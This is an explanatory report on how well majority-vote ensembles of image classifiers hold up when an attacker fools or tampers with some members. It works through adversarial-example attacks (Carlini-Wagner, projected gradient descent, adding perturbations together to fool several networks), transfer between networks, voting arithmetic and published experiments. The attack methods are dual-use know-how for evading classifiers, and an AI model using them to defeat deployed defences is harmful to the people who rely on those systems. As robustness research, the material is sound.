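# Majority voting over neural networks when an attacker has broken some of them

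## What it means to break a member of a voting ensemble

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. An ensemble classifier passes the same input to several networks, called its members, and combines their answers into one. Under a majority vote, the label with the most votes wins. Engineers mostly build ensembles for accuracy, since the members' mistakes partly cancel out. Some security researchers have also hoped that an ensemble would still give the right label when an attacker makes a few members answer wrongly.

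Whether the hope is reasonable depends on what the attacker did to those few members, and on what the attacker knows about the others.

### Logits and adversarial examples

The last layers of a classifier produce one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

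With two labels, softmax turns logits of 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and logits of 5 and 0 into 0.993 and 0.007. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted label is the one with the largest logit.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image network GoogLeNet gave the photograph a different label.

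Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change, $C$ the label the network outputs, and $t$ the wrong label the attacker wants. The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, which is easier to achieve.

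$D$ measures the size of the change, usually in one of two norms. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite ways. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255, a common $L_\infty$ limit, gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller $L_2$ distance, 1, but its $L_\infty$ distance is also 1, about 32 times that limit. A perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, is therefore hard to interpret without its norm.

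### Two standard attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. The condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ is hard for standard optimisers to handle, so Carlini and Wagner swap it for a penalty on the logits $Z$. In the $L_2$ version the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty $f$ stays positive while some other label outscores $t$. Once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead doesn't lower $f$ any further. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels, and a binary search finds a weight $c$ just large enough for the attack to work. Carlini and Wagner normally set $\kappa$ to zero, which leaves the image right at the edge of the region the network labels $t$. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger change to the image but makes the network more confident in the wrong label. They recommend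 such high-confidence examples for testing whether an image made against one network also fools another, so $\kappa$ matters a good deal when the target is a group of networks.

Projected gradient descent works the other way round. It fixes the budget first and then does as much damage as it can inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

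$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the network with parameters $\theta$ does worse at predicting the true label $y$. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted set $S$ around the original if it leaves. The attacker repeats this from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better.

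Carlini-Wagner returns a distance for each image, while projected gradient descent returns success or failure at a stated budget. If Carlini-Wagner fools a network on every image, one therefore still needs to know how far the images had to move to judge the network's robustness.

Researchers summarise the results of the second kind of test as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when attacked within the budget. Any measured value is an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner point out that a failed attack may have been weak, and that only a proof can give a lower bound.

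### Counting votes and adding logits

Let $F_i(x)$ be the label that member $i$ outputs. The majority vote counts the members behind each label $j$ and returns the label with the highest count:

$$n_j(x) = |\{i : F_i(x)=j\}|, \qquad F(x) = \arg\max_j n_j(x)$$

Some ensembles output a label only if a strict majority of members vote for it. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020), at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ of the $n$ members must agree on a label, and the ensemble rejects the input otherwise.

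The main alternative to majority voting is to add or average the members' logits and take the label with the largest total. This keeps information about confidence, but it can let one fooled member outweigh the others. Suppose two members each give "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, and a third, which the attacker has fooled, gives them 0 and 5. The totals are 4 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", so the averaged ensemble outputs "dog", while a majority vote outputs "cat", two to one.

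In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three networks that had each gone through a different form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). They attacked the ensemble on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With summed logits, its robust accuracy was 51.9%. On the same attack images, two of the members were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and pulled the sum towards the wrong label. When they switched to a vote, their attacks could not push robust accuracy below 57.4%.

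Part of the gap in that comparison could reflect a harder search. A count of votes changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient to follow, so the vote had to be attacked with different methods. The best single member also reached 54.86% by itself, so the gain from voting is real but modest. Voting can also hurt because it ignores confidence, so two members that narrowly favor the wrong answer will outvote one that strongly favors the right one.

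### Fooled members and tampered members

A network can be compromised in two ways, which the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes by when the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a network that is already trained and running. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the model's parameters.

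If an attacker alters the weights of one network in five, that network may vote wrongly on any input, but the other four keep their weights and cast the same votes as before. Poisoning one member's training set also affects only that member, provided no other member learned from it.

A fooled member's weights are intact, but the attacker has altered its input. Even if the attacker computed the perturbation from only one of the five networks, the other four classify the same altered pixels, and the perturbation can also fool them because the voting rule does not prevent it.

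An input that fools one member often fools the others as well. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, and that a perturbation causes errors because of its direction and doesn't have to reach one exact point. A direction that causes errors in one network is therefore likely to cause them in the others. They tested this on an ensemble of twelve networks that read handwritten digits. Images aimed at a single member gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, against 91.1% for images aimed at all twelve. The attack allowed large perturbations and none of the networks had any defence, so the results are weak evidence about hardened members. They do show that, without defences, an attack on one member can't be assumed to affect only that member.

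This spread from one network to another is called transfer, and most of the evidence on voting defences depends on how much of it occurs. From here on, a "broken member" is one that gives a wrong label because of the attacker, by either route. The route determines whether the remaining votes can still count as independent.

### What the attacker knows

"White-box" has a similar double meaning. Carlini and Wagner use it for complete access to one network, including its architecture and all its parameters. NIST defines it as full knowledge of the system, including any defences. The two definitions nearly coincide for a single network but differ for an ensemble, because an attacker can know everything about two members and nothing about the parameters of the rest. NIST would classify that case as a gray-box attack, its term for the range between full knowledge and almost none. This report uses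 the more specific term "partial white-box attacker". A complete white-box attacker knows every member, the voting rule and the distribution of any random noise in the system, but not the future random draws. Jonas and Evans assume a complete white-box attacker.

Suppose five members, A to E, all correctly classify a handwritten 7. An attacker can change the result of the vote to 1 by making three of them output 1, whatever the other two output.

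The partial attacker has copies of A and B, and so can run both on any candidate image, read their logits, follow their gradients and find the smallest change that makes both output 1. Two votes are then certain. The attacker can only guess how C, D and E will vote. One option is to train stand-ins on similar data and attack those too. Another is to raise $\kappa$, so that the image lands well past the decision boundaries of A and B, and hope that a third member also outputs 1. Without some way to query the real system, the attacker cannot find out whether a third member does so before submitting the image.

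The complete attacker runs all five and knows the tally in advance. The problem is now

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that at least three of } F_A, \dots, F_E \text{ output 1 on } x+\delta$$

Five members form ten possible trios, and the attacker can choose the one that can be fooled with the smallest change to the input. The vote has no gradient, which is inconvenient, but the attacker has the gradients of every member's logits.

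If no permitted change makes any three members misclassify an image, the ensemble is robust on that image, and further information would not help the complete attacker. When the partial attacker fails, a change that works may still exist, and the attacker might need only a leaked copy of C to find it.

### The resilience claim

The idea that this kind of vote withstands an attack on some of its members can be traced fairly precisely to Liang and Samavi (2020), *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*. They set out to repair defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on the softened softmax outputs of another, after the Carlini-Wagner attack had defeated it. They intended the ensemble to improve accuracy and to provide "resilience in the combined network when some of the networks are under ...".

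They assume that the attacker can defeat a subset of the networks and may know those networks fully, and conclude that their model covers "complete white-box attacks". In the terms above, this is a partial white-box attacker. Their experiments match this narrower meaning, since they craft images against one, two or three of fifty networks and then check how the whole ensemble votes. Readers who take "complete" to mean the entire ensemble will think the defence faced a much harder test than it did.

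Liang and Samavi also do not say how many networks count as "some". They set no numerical limit on the changes to an input and ask only that they be reasonably unnoticeable. They support their claim with an argument about accuracy. If the members succeed independently, requiring all of them to be right is too strict, while relying on the largest group that agrees leaves many more ways to succeed. But a crafted input shared by all the members makes their errors depend on one another. The defence also adds random noise to each input, and for this part Liang and Samavi assume that the attacker cannot rebuild the original network offline. They grant that an exact copy would defeat it. They therefore assume attackers with different knowledge for the two parts of the defence.

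Their own abstract is more cautious than the claim. It describes a mechanism that improves accuracy "but does not always increase robustness". The abstract of the later journal version, Liang and Samavi (2023) in *Applied Intelligence*, identifies that mechanism as the ensemble.

The voting design comes from PATE, a method with a different purpose, which is to protect the people whose records a network learns from. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). PATE splits the private data into disjoint parts and trains one "teacher" network on each. It then adds random noise to the teachers' vote counts and uses the winning labels to train a "student", the only network that goes into service. Each person's record is in only one part, so changing it can alter at most one vote, and the privacy proof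 depends on that limit.

Voting protects privacy in PATE because each training record can affect only one teacher's vote. That limit does not apply to an adversarial example, which every voter receives. Training the voters on disjoint data does not restore the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same adversarial example often fools networks whose training sets have nothing in common.

Researchers still build on the design. In *DENL*, Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023) keep the vote and the input noise but give the members different architectures, in the hope that their failures will be less similar. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies voting to committees of language models that judge text, and includes a theorem for committees with an odd number of members. If a majority of the members all give the same verdict on every version of the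 input that the budget permits, the committee's verdict cannot change within that budget.

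## How many broken members a majority vote can carry

Suppose 50 members all classify a photograph correctly. If an attacker makes 24 of them vote for the same wrong label, the right label still wins, 26 to 24. A 25th broken member produces a tie. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever the attacker did or knew. Predicting how many members will vote wrongly is much harder, and the number depends largely on whether they fail independently.

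### The half-gap rule

Let the winning label A have $n_A$ votes and the runner-up B have $n_B$, so that the vote gap is $g = n_A - n_B$. A member that switches from A to B takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, which closes the gap by two. After $b$ switches, A still leads if

$$n_A - b > n_B + b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad b < \frac{g}{2}$$

An attacker who can choose which wrong label the broken members vote for does best to choose the runner-up, since every other wrong label starts at least as far behind. Broken members do less damage if they scatter their votes or abstain. An abstention closes the gap by only one vote. The table shows how many broken members a unanimous vote of 50 members can tolerate in a ten-class problem.

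| What the broken members do | Most votes wins | Strict majority of all 50 required |
|---|---|---|
| All switch to one wrong label | 24 | 24 |
| Scatter evenly over the nine wrong labels | 44 | 24 |
| Abstain | 49 | 24 |

The first row is the safe one to plan for, since a targeted attack pushes every member towards the same label.

Ordinary mistakes reduce the number of broken members a majority vote can carry. If 40 of the 50 members are right and the other ten agree on one wrong label, the right label leads by 30 votes and still wins after the attacker switches 14 correct members to that wrong label. If the most common wrong label has only two of those ten votes, the lead is 38 and the right label still wins after 18 switches.

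*Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* (Kovács, Gunics and colleagues, 2025) defines "voting robustness" as the smallest number of predictions that must change to alter the decision, then equates it with the whole vote gap. This can overstate the number by a factor of almost two. In the paper's example, a 6–4 vote, the gap is two and overturning the result does take two switches. In a 10–0 vote, though, the gap is ten and six switches are enough.

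The same authors also tested the effect of a single tampered member. They built ensembles of five digit-reading networks, averaged the members' probabilities, and replaced one member with a network trained on only seven of the ten digits. Accuracy fell by at most 0.16%. These conditions were close to the best case for an ensemble, because the other four networks were intact and the test images were ordinary.

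The $b$ in the rule counts every member that votes wrongly because of the attack, including any that a crafted image fools by transfer.

### Chance errors among the other members

Take an odd number $n$ of members, of which $b$ are broken and agree on one wrong label. Let each of the others err independently with probability $q$, and assume pessimistically that all wrong votes go to that same label. The vote then fails with probability

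$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2-b}^{n-b} \binom{n-b}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-b-j}$$

With 11 members and 3 broken, the vote fails if at least three of the other eight err. This happens about 3.8% of the time if $q$ is 0.1 and about 45% if $q$ is 0.3. With no broken members, the failure rates would be 0.03% and 7.8%. The half-gap rule allows up to five broken members, but three are enough to make failure roughly 130 times as likely when $q$ is 0.1.

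The jump to 45% comes from a threshold. If a share $\beta$ of a very large ensemble is broken, the right label wins only when

$$q < \frac{1/2-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

For $\beta = 3/11$ the threshold is 0.3125, so an error rate of 0.3 is just under it. Adding members helps a great deal well below the threshold but hardly at all near it. With 15 of 55 members broken, the same proportion, the failure rate drops to about 0.009% at $q = 0.1$ but only to 42% at $q = 0.3$. A crafted image can also raise $q$ if it transfers to the unbroken members.

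### What independence would guarantee

Condorcet proved the classic result about majorities in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that voters choose between two options and that each voter is right independently, with the same probability above one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only) and tends to 1. It tends to 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of right votes approaches the individual probability of being right.

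Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, carry this over to classifiers under attack. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform nearly as well as the best one on a given task. They take an odd number $k$ of such models and assume that the attack fools each with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below one half. If the failures are independent,

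$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le e^{-k\,D_{KL}(\frac12\|p)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At $p = 0.1$, each extra member multiplies the bound by 0.6, so the bound is 0.36% for 11 members and about five in a trillion for 51. At $p = 0.3$, the factor is 0.917, and the bound for 51 members is still 1.2%.

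A member that the attacker has certainly broken fails with probability 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The same argument works for the other $n-b$ members if the threshold of one half is replaced by $a = \frac{(n+1)/2-b}{n-b}$, the share of them that must err for the vote to fail. The bound becomes $e^{-(n-b)D_{KL}(a\|q)}$, provided $q$ is below $a$. For 11 members with 3 broken, the bound is 12% at $q = 0.1$ and 90% at $q = 0.3$. The exact values are 3.8% and 45%, so the bound is valid but loose.

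The main concern is the assumption that members fail independently. Hsu and colleagues suggest that sufficiently diverse models might fail almost independently, but they do not prove that any real ensemble does. They also show that two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. A member that nearly always agrees with the broken one on attacked images will therefore fail along with it.

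Their second theorem allows the failures of any two members to have a correlation of up to $\rho$:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \frac{V}{V+(\frac12-p)^2}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the largest variance that the share of fooled members can have. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1/6$, the bound is 12% for 11 members, which is worse than the 10% error rate of a single member. As $k$ grows, the bound falls only to 8.6%. This is an upper bound, so the true failure rate could still go to zero, depending on where the correlation comes from.

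### Common causes

Suppose that on 4% of attacked images the perturbation disturbs a feature that every member relies on, and each member errs on these images with probability 0.7. On the other 96%, each errs with probability 0.075. The members err independently within each kind of image. Each member's overall error rate is then 0.1, and the correlation between any two members' errors is 1/6, the same values as before.

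A majority vote of eleven such members is wrong on 3.7% of images, compared with 0.03% if their errors were fully independent. With 101 members, the rate rises to 4.0%. The added members remove almost all failures on 96% of the images but make a wrong majority more likely on the other 4%.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result. Let $S$ stand for everything the members have in common, and let $p(S)$ be the chance that a member is right once $S$ is fixed. If the members are independent given $S$, then

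$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\big(p(S) < \tfrac12\big)$$

Philosophers who study juries have found essentially the same limit. Witnesses who seem honest but lie will mislead all the jurors together, and adding jurors does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". The claim that they are better needs an extra condition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, and the same must hold for every pair of competences equally far above and below one half. The example above violates this condition, which is why 101 members do slightly worse than 11.

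Correlation alone does not create a floor. If the shared factor lowers each member's chance of being right from 0.95 to 0.6 but never below one half, the votes are correlated, yet a large enough ensemble still gets the answer right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that, under persistent correlation, the share of right votes keeps fluctuating however many members vote. These fluctuations matter only if they take the share below one half.

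Correlation does make each extra member worth less. By the calculation in *Odds Law*, the vote share of $n$ members with correlation $\gamma$ is about as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten.

Some models treat the shared factor as a normally distributed variable. Because such a variable is unbounded, it sometimes pushes the members' accuracy below one half, so any positive correlation puts a floor under the majority's error rate, however many members vote. For members of accuracy $\alpha$ the floor is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{\rho}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the normal variables that drive the errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes a proof. *State-dependent error correlations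 shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same kind of model to correlations measured between language models from different families, which ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, an infinitely large committee would still fail roughly 4% to 18% of the time, which is between 21% and 90% of the single-agent error rate.

### Evidence that independent work fails together

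Software engineers had a similar hope for voting long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The argument for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

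Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision.

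No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a vote among all of them would have been right on every one of the million tests. A system with three versions is at greater risk, because two versions failing on the same input are enough to defeat the vote. Knight and Leveson do not reject voting altogether, but they warn that it may be less reliable than the independence theory predicts. They suggest holding off on N-version programming in systems where a failure could endanger lives until there is more evidence. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot show that versions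 fail independently.

Language models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a set of legal questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If so, the accurate models that an engineer would most like to include may add the least independence to the vote.

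All of these tests used ordinary or random inputs, and nobody searched for inputs that would make the programs fail. The 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed were about 0.13% of the total, but an attacker who knew the programs could submit one of them every time. Similarly, the 4% in the example above applies only when the sender doesn't choose which images to send. We can therefore learn little about how members will behave under attack by measuring their independence on ordinary data.

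### Liang and Samavi's success formula

Liang and Samavi support their voting defence with a formula of their own. They consider every partition $h$ of the set $S$ of members, meaning every way to divide the members into groups. They write $L_h$ for the largest group in the partition and $P(L_h)$ for the probability that everyone in that group is right. They then give the probability that the vote succeeds as

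$$\sum_{h\in\delta(S)} P(L_h)$$

where $\delta(S)$ is the set of all partitions.

This sum can exceed 1, so it cannot be a probability. For two members that are each right with probability 0.9, independently, the partition that keeps them together contributes 0.81 and the one that separates them contributes 0.9, for a total of 1.71. For three such members, the total is about 4.06. The sum can exceed 1 because the events overlap. Whenever both members are right, the first member is also right, so the sum includes that outcome twice.

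To include each outcome once, one has to say which members are right and also that all the others are wrong. For $m$ independent members, where member $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the chance that a strict majority is right is

$$\sum_{|T|>m/2}\;\prod_{i\in T}p_i\prod_{i\notin T}(1-p_i)$$

where $T$ is the set of members that are right. This gives 0.81 for the two members and 0.972 for three.

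The mistake matters for the argument because Liang and Samavi infer from the large number of partitions that voting can have a high chance of success. Adding members increases the number of partitions, but that number doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. For example, eleven independent members that are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only about 25% of the time. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which count actual votes. They acknowledge that an exact calculation would need the correlations between members, and they estimate the vote's behaviour by simulation instead.

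### Abstaining when the vote is close

Liang and Samavi add a rule that the ensemble declines to answer or gives a warning when the top two labels have similar support. To decide what counts as similar, they use a statistical test that Hung and Fithian (2016) developed in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* to tell when the leader of an opinion poll is really ahead.

The test uses only the $n_A$ votes for the winner and the $n_B$ votes for the runner-up. It computes how often a fair coin, tossed $n_A + n_B$ times, would give a split at least as lopsided in either direction. If that probability is below 5%, the ensemble outputs the winning label. Hung and Fithian use the example of an Iowa poll in which the leader had 276 votes and the runner-up 214. A fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 0.6% of the time, so the lead passes the test.

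The test has to cover both directions because the winner is picked after the votes are counted, and either label could have won by luck. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, shows that a one-sided test is enough for the weaker claim that the winner is at least as popular as the other candidate. Sood also corrects two of the original claims, one about ties and one about relaxing the 5% level when there are few candidates. The second correction does not affect the ensemble rule, which keeps the level at 5%.

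With 50 votes split between two labels, 33 to 17 is the narrowest result that passes, with a p-value of about 0.033. A vote of 32 to 18 gives about 0.065 and fails. The smallest accepted lead is therefore 16 votes, and by the half-gap rule the winning label stays ahead through seven further switches. The lead can be smaller when the votes are spread over more labels. In a ten-class problem, 14 votes for the winner and 4 for each other label pass, but the winner then stays ahead through only four switches.

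The abstention rule makes a wrong answer harder to force but a refusal fairly easy, which may or may not suit the application. If all 50 members initially vote for the correct label, an attacker must switch 33 of them to one wrong label to make the ensemble output it, compared with 26 without the rule. Switching 18 to that label is enough to make the ensemble abstain.

The 5% figure, however, is only meaningful if the votes are drawn independently from the same population, like answers from randomly chosen people. Fifty networks that all receive the same crafted image do not vote independently. If their votes have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and a 6–2 result among eight voters has a p-value of 0.29, far too high to pass the test. The test also cannot distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer. If a crafted image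 fools all 50 members into the same wrong label, the p-value is about two in a quadrillion, and the ensemble outputs that label without any warning.

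## Experiments in which one, two or three members are attacked

Researchers test how well an ensemble withstands an attack on a few members by crafting adversarial examples against only those members and submitting the images to the whole ensemble. The share of these images that the ensemble still labels correctly is its transfer accuracy. This is usually higher than its robust accuracy, which is measured when the attack targets the whole ensemble.

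Most of the direct evidence comes from four studies, all from before 2025. They used small networks and small images from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes) and a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes.

### One attacked member

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks that averaging over many networks would remove. They trained twelve networks to classify digits, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights, the order of the training images and the units that dropout switched off. The attack took one step, moving every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the direction that raised the loss. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attacker used all twelve members to compute this step, and still 87.9% when the attacker used only one.

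Goodfellow and colleagues probably averaged the twelve outputs, since their paper discusses averaging and never mentions a vote. Their figures are not an exact result for majority voting, but given how badly the average did, it seems unlikely that enough members read the altered digits correctly for a vote to succeed. Attacks transferred less well to a network that had gone through adversarial training. That network misread 19.6% of the images made against an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misread 40.9% of the images made against the adversarially trained one.

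In a later study that did count votes, *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They trained pools of ten, twenty and fifty networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. The attacker knew everything about one network, drawn at random from the pool. For each of 1,000 test images, Zhou and colleagues compared the labels from the attacked network, another randomly drawn network and the majority vote of the pool. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives their results for targeted projected gradient descent with a pool of ten.

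| Images | $L_\infty$ budget | Attacked network | Randomly drawn network | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 74.5% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 43.5% | 71.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 15.8% | 58.1% | 66.5% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 85.4% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 55.8% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 28.0% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 91.1% |
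| Traffic signs | 0.06 | 46.5% | 64.7% | 74.9% |
| Traffic signs | 0.09 | 26.4% | 51.2% | 60.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, the vote was right slightly more often than a single network on unattacked images (84.2%). Most of this protection came from the attack failing to transfer to the other networks, and voting added less. The random draw sometimes picked the attacked network, which lowers the accuracy in the fourth column. At 0.03 the ten repetitions had a standard deviation of 13.7 points, about what two such draws would produce. If so, an unattacked network was right about 79% of the time and the vote added some six points. At a budget of 0.01, where the attack did little harm, the vote was five points more accurate than a random network. The gain from voting was thus close to the ordinary accuracy gain from any ensemble.

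The attacked network also wasn't fully broken. At a budget of 0.03, it still classified 43.5% of the photographs correctly, although it had no defence and the attacker knew all its weights. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that reduced a different defence to 0% accuracy at almost the same budget. They ran their own attack for only ten steps in the targeted tests, and they suspect that their version, designed to cope with randomness, is inefficient against a fixed network.

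Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the Carlini-Wagner attack are a better test, because the attacked network classified at most 0.1% of the images correctly. They varied $\kappa$, the lead in logits that the attacker requires for the wrong label.

| Images | Size of vote | $\kappa=0$ | $\kappa=5$ | $\kappa=10$ | $\kappa=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 63.7% |
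| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 86.9% | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| MNIST | 50 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 67.4% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 84.8% | 77.8% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 88.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 47.9% |

If all ten members would otherwise vote correctly, the majority stays correct even when four are broken. In this experiment the attacker targeted only one member, but at $\kappa=20$ the vote was wrong on about a third of the MNIST digits and more than half of the traffic signs. Using fifty networks instead of ten raised accuracy by about four points on MNIST and on traffic signs, but did not raise it on CIFAR-10. This pattern is expected when a shared cause makes the members fail together.

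The images at $\kappa=20$ were visibly degraded, which Zhou and colleagues count as a disadvantage for the attacker. Yet these images had changed less, in $L_2$ distance, than many that the vote still classified correctly, so the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how many unknown members it will fool. On MNIST the average distance was 2.8 at $\kappa=20$, where the vote of ten scored 63.3%. Projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.2 changed the digits by 5.5 on average, and the vote scored 98.4%. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 1.15 at $\kappa=20$ and 1.60 for projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.03.

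Voting appears to do better against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, with ten networks reaching 98.5% accuracy on MNIST at $\kappa=20$, but these results are harder to trust. The average change to a digit stayed at about 1.2 for every value of $\kappa$, even though a larger lead should require a larger change. The votes' untargeted and targeted accuracies at $\kappa=0$ are also identical on all three datasets, which suggests a copying error.

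### Adding up the perturbations for two or three members

Liang and Samavi attacked more than one member at a time. Their fifty networks shared one architecture, and each used a different softmax temperature, a constant that divides the logits during training. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against every network separately, once for each of the nine wrong labels. For a "superimposition" attack on two members, they took the two smallest of the fifty perturbations for a given image and wrong label and applied both to the image:

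$$x' = x + \delta_a + \delta_b$$

The attack on three members adds a third. They suspected that the combination might yield changes that work against many networks, including ones the attacker had not attacked.

The table gives the accuracy of the vote by itself, with random noise added to each input at query time, and with both the noise and the 5% abstention rule. The percentages in the last column cover only the images on which the ensemble gave an answer.

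| Images | Members attacked | Vote before attack | Average member under attack | Vote | Vote with noise | Noise and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 100% | not given | 90.5% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 2 | 100% | 55.3% | 66.3% | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | 3 | 100% | 21.9% | 22.2% | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.3% | not given | 89.3% | 88.0% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 90.0% | 66.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% | 91.6% |
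| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95.0% | 69.3% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 98.5% |

The third row is the most important result in these studies. An attack built from three of the fifty members cut the vote's accuracy to 22.2%, although a unanimous vote would keep its result if 24 members switched. That margin is still correct, but the attack broke far more than three members. The average member read 95.5% of these digits correctly before the attack, so about 48 of the fifty were right on a typical image, compared with about 11 afterwards. The three attacked members can account for only three of the 37 lost votes, so transfer to other members must have caused the other 34 or so.

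Voting then added almost nothing, since the average member was right 21.9% of the time and the vote 22.2%. This suggests that the members succeeded and failed on the same images. The two scores would match if nearly all fifty members read the same fifth or so of the altered digits correctly and misread the rest. On CIFAR-10, where the average member was still right well over half the time, voting raised accuracy from 69.3% to 88.9%.

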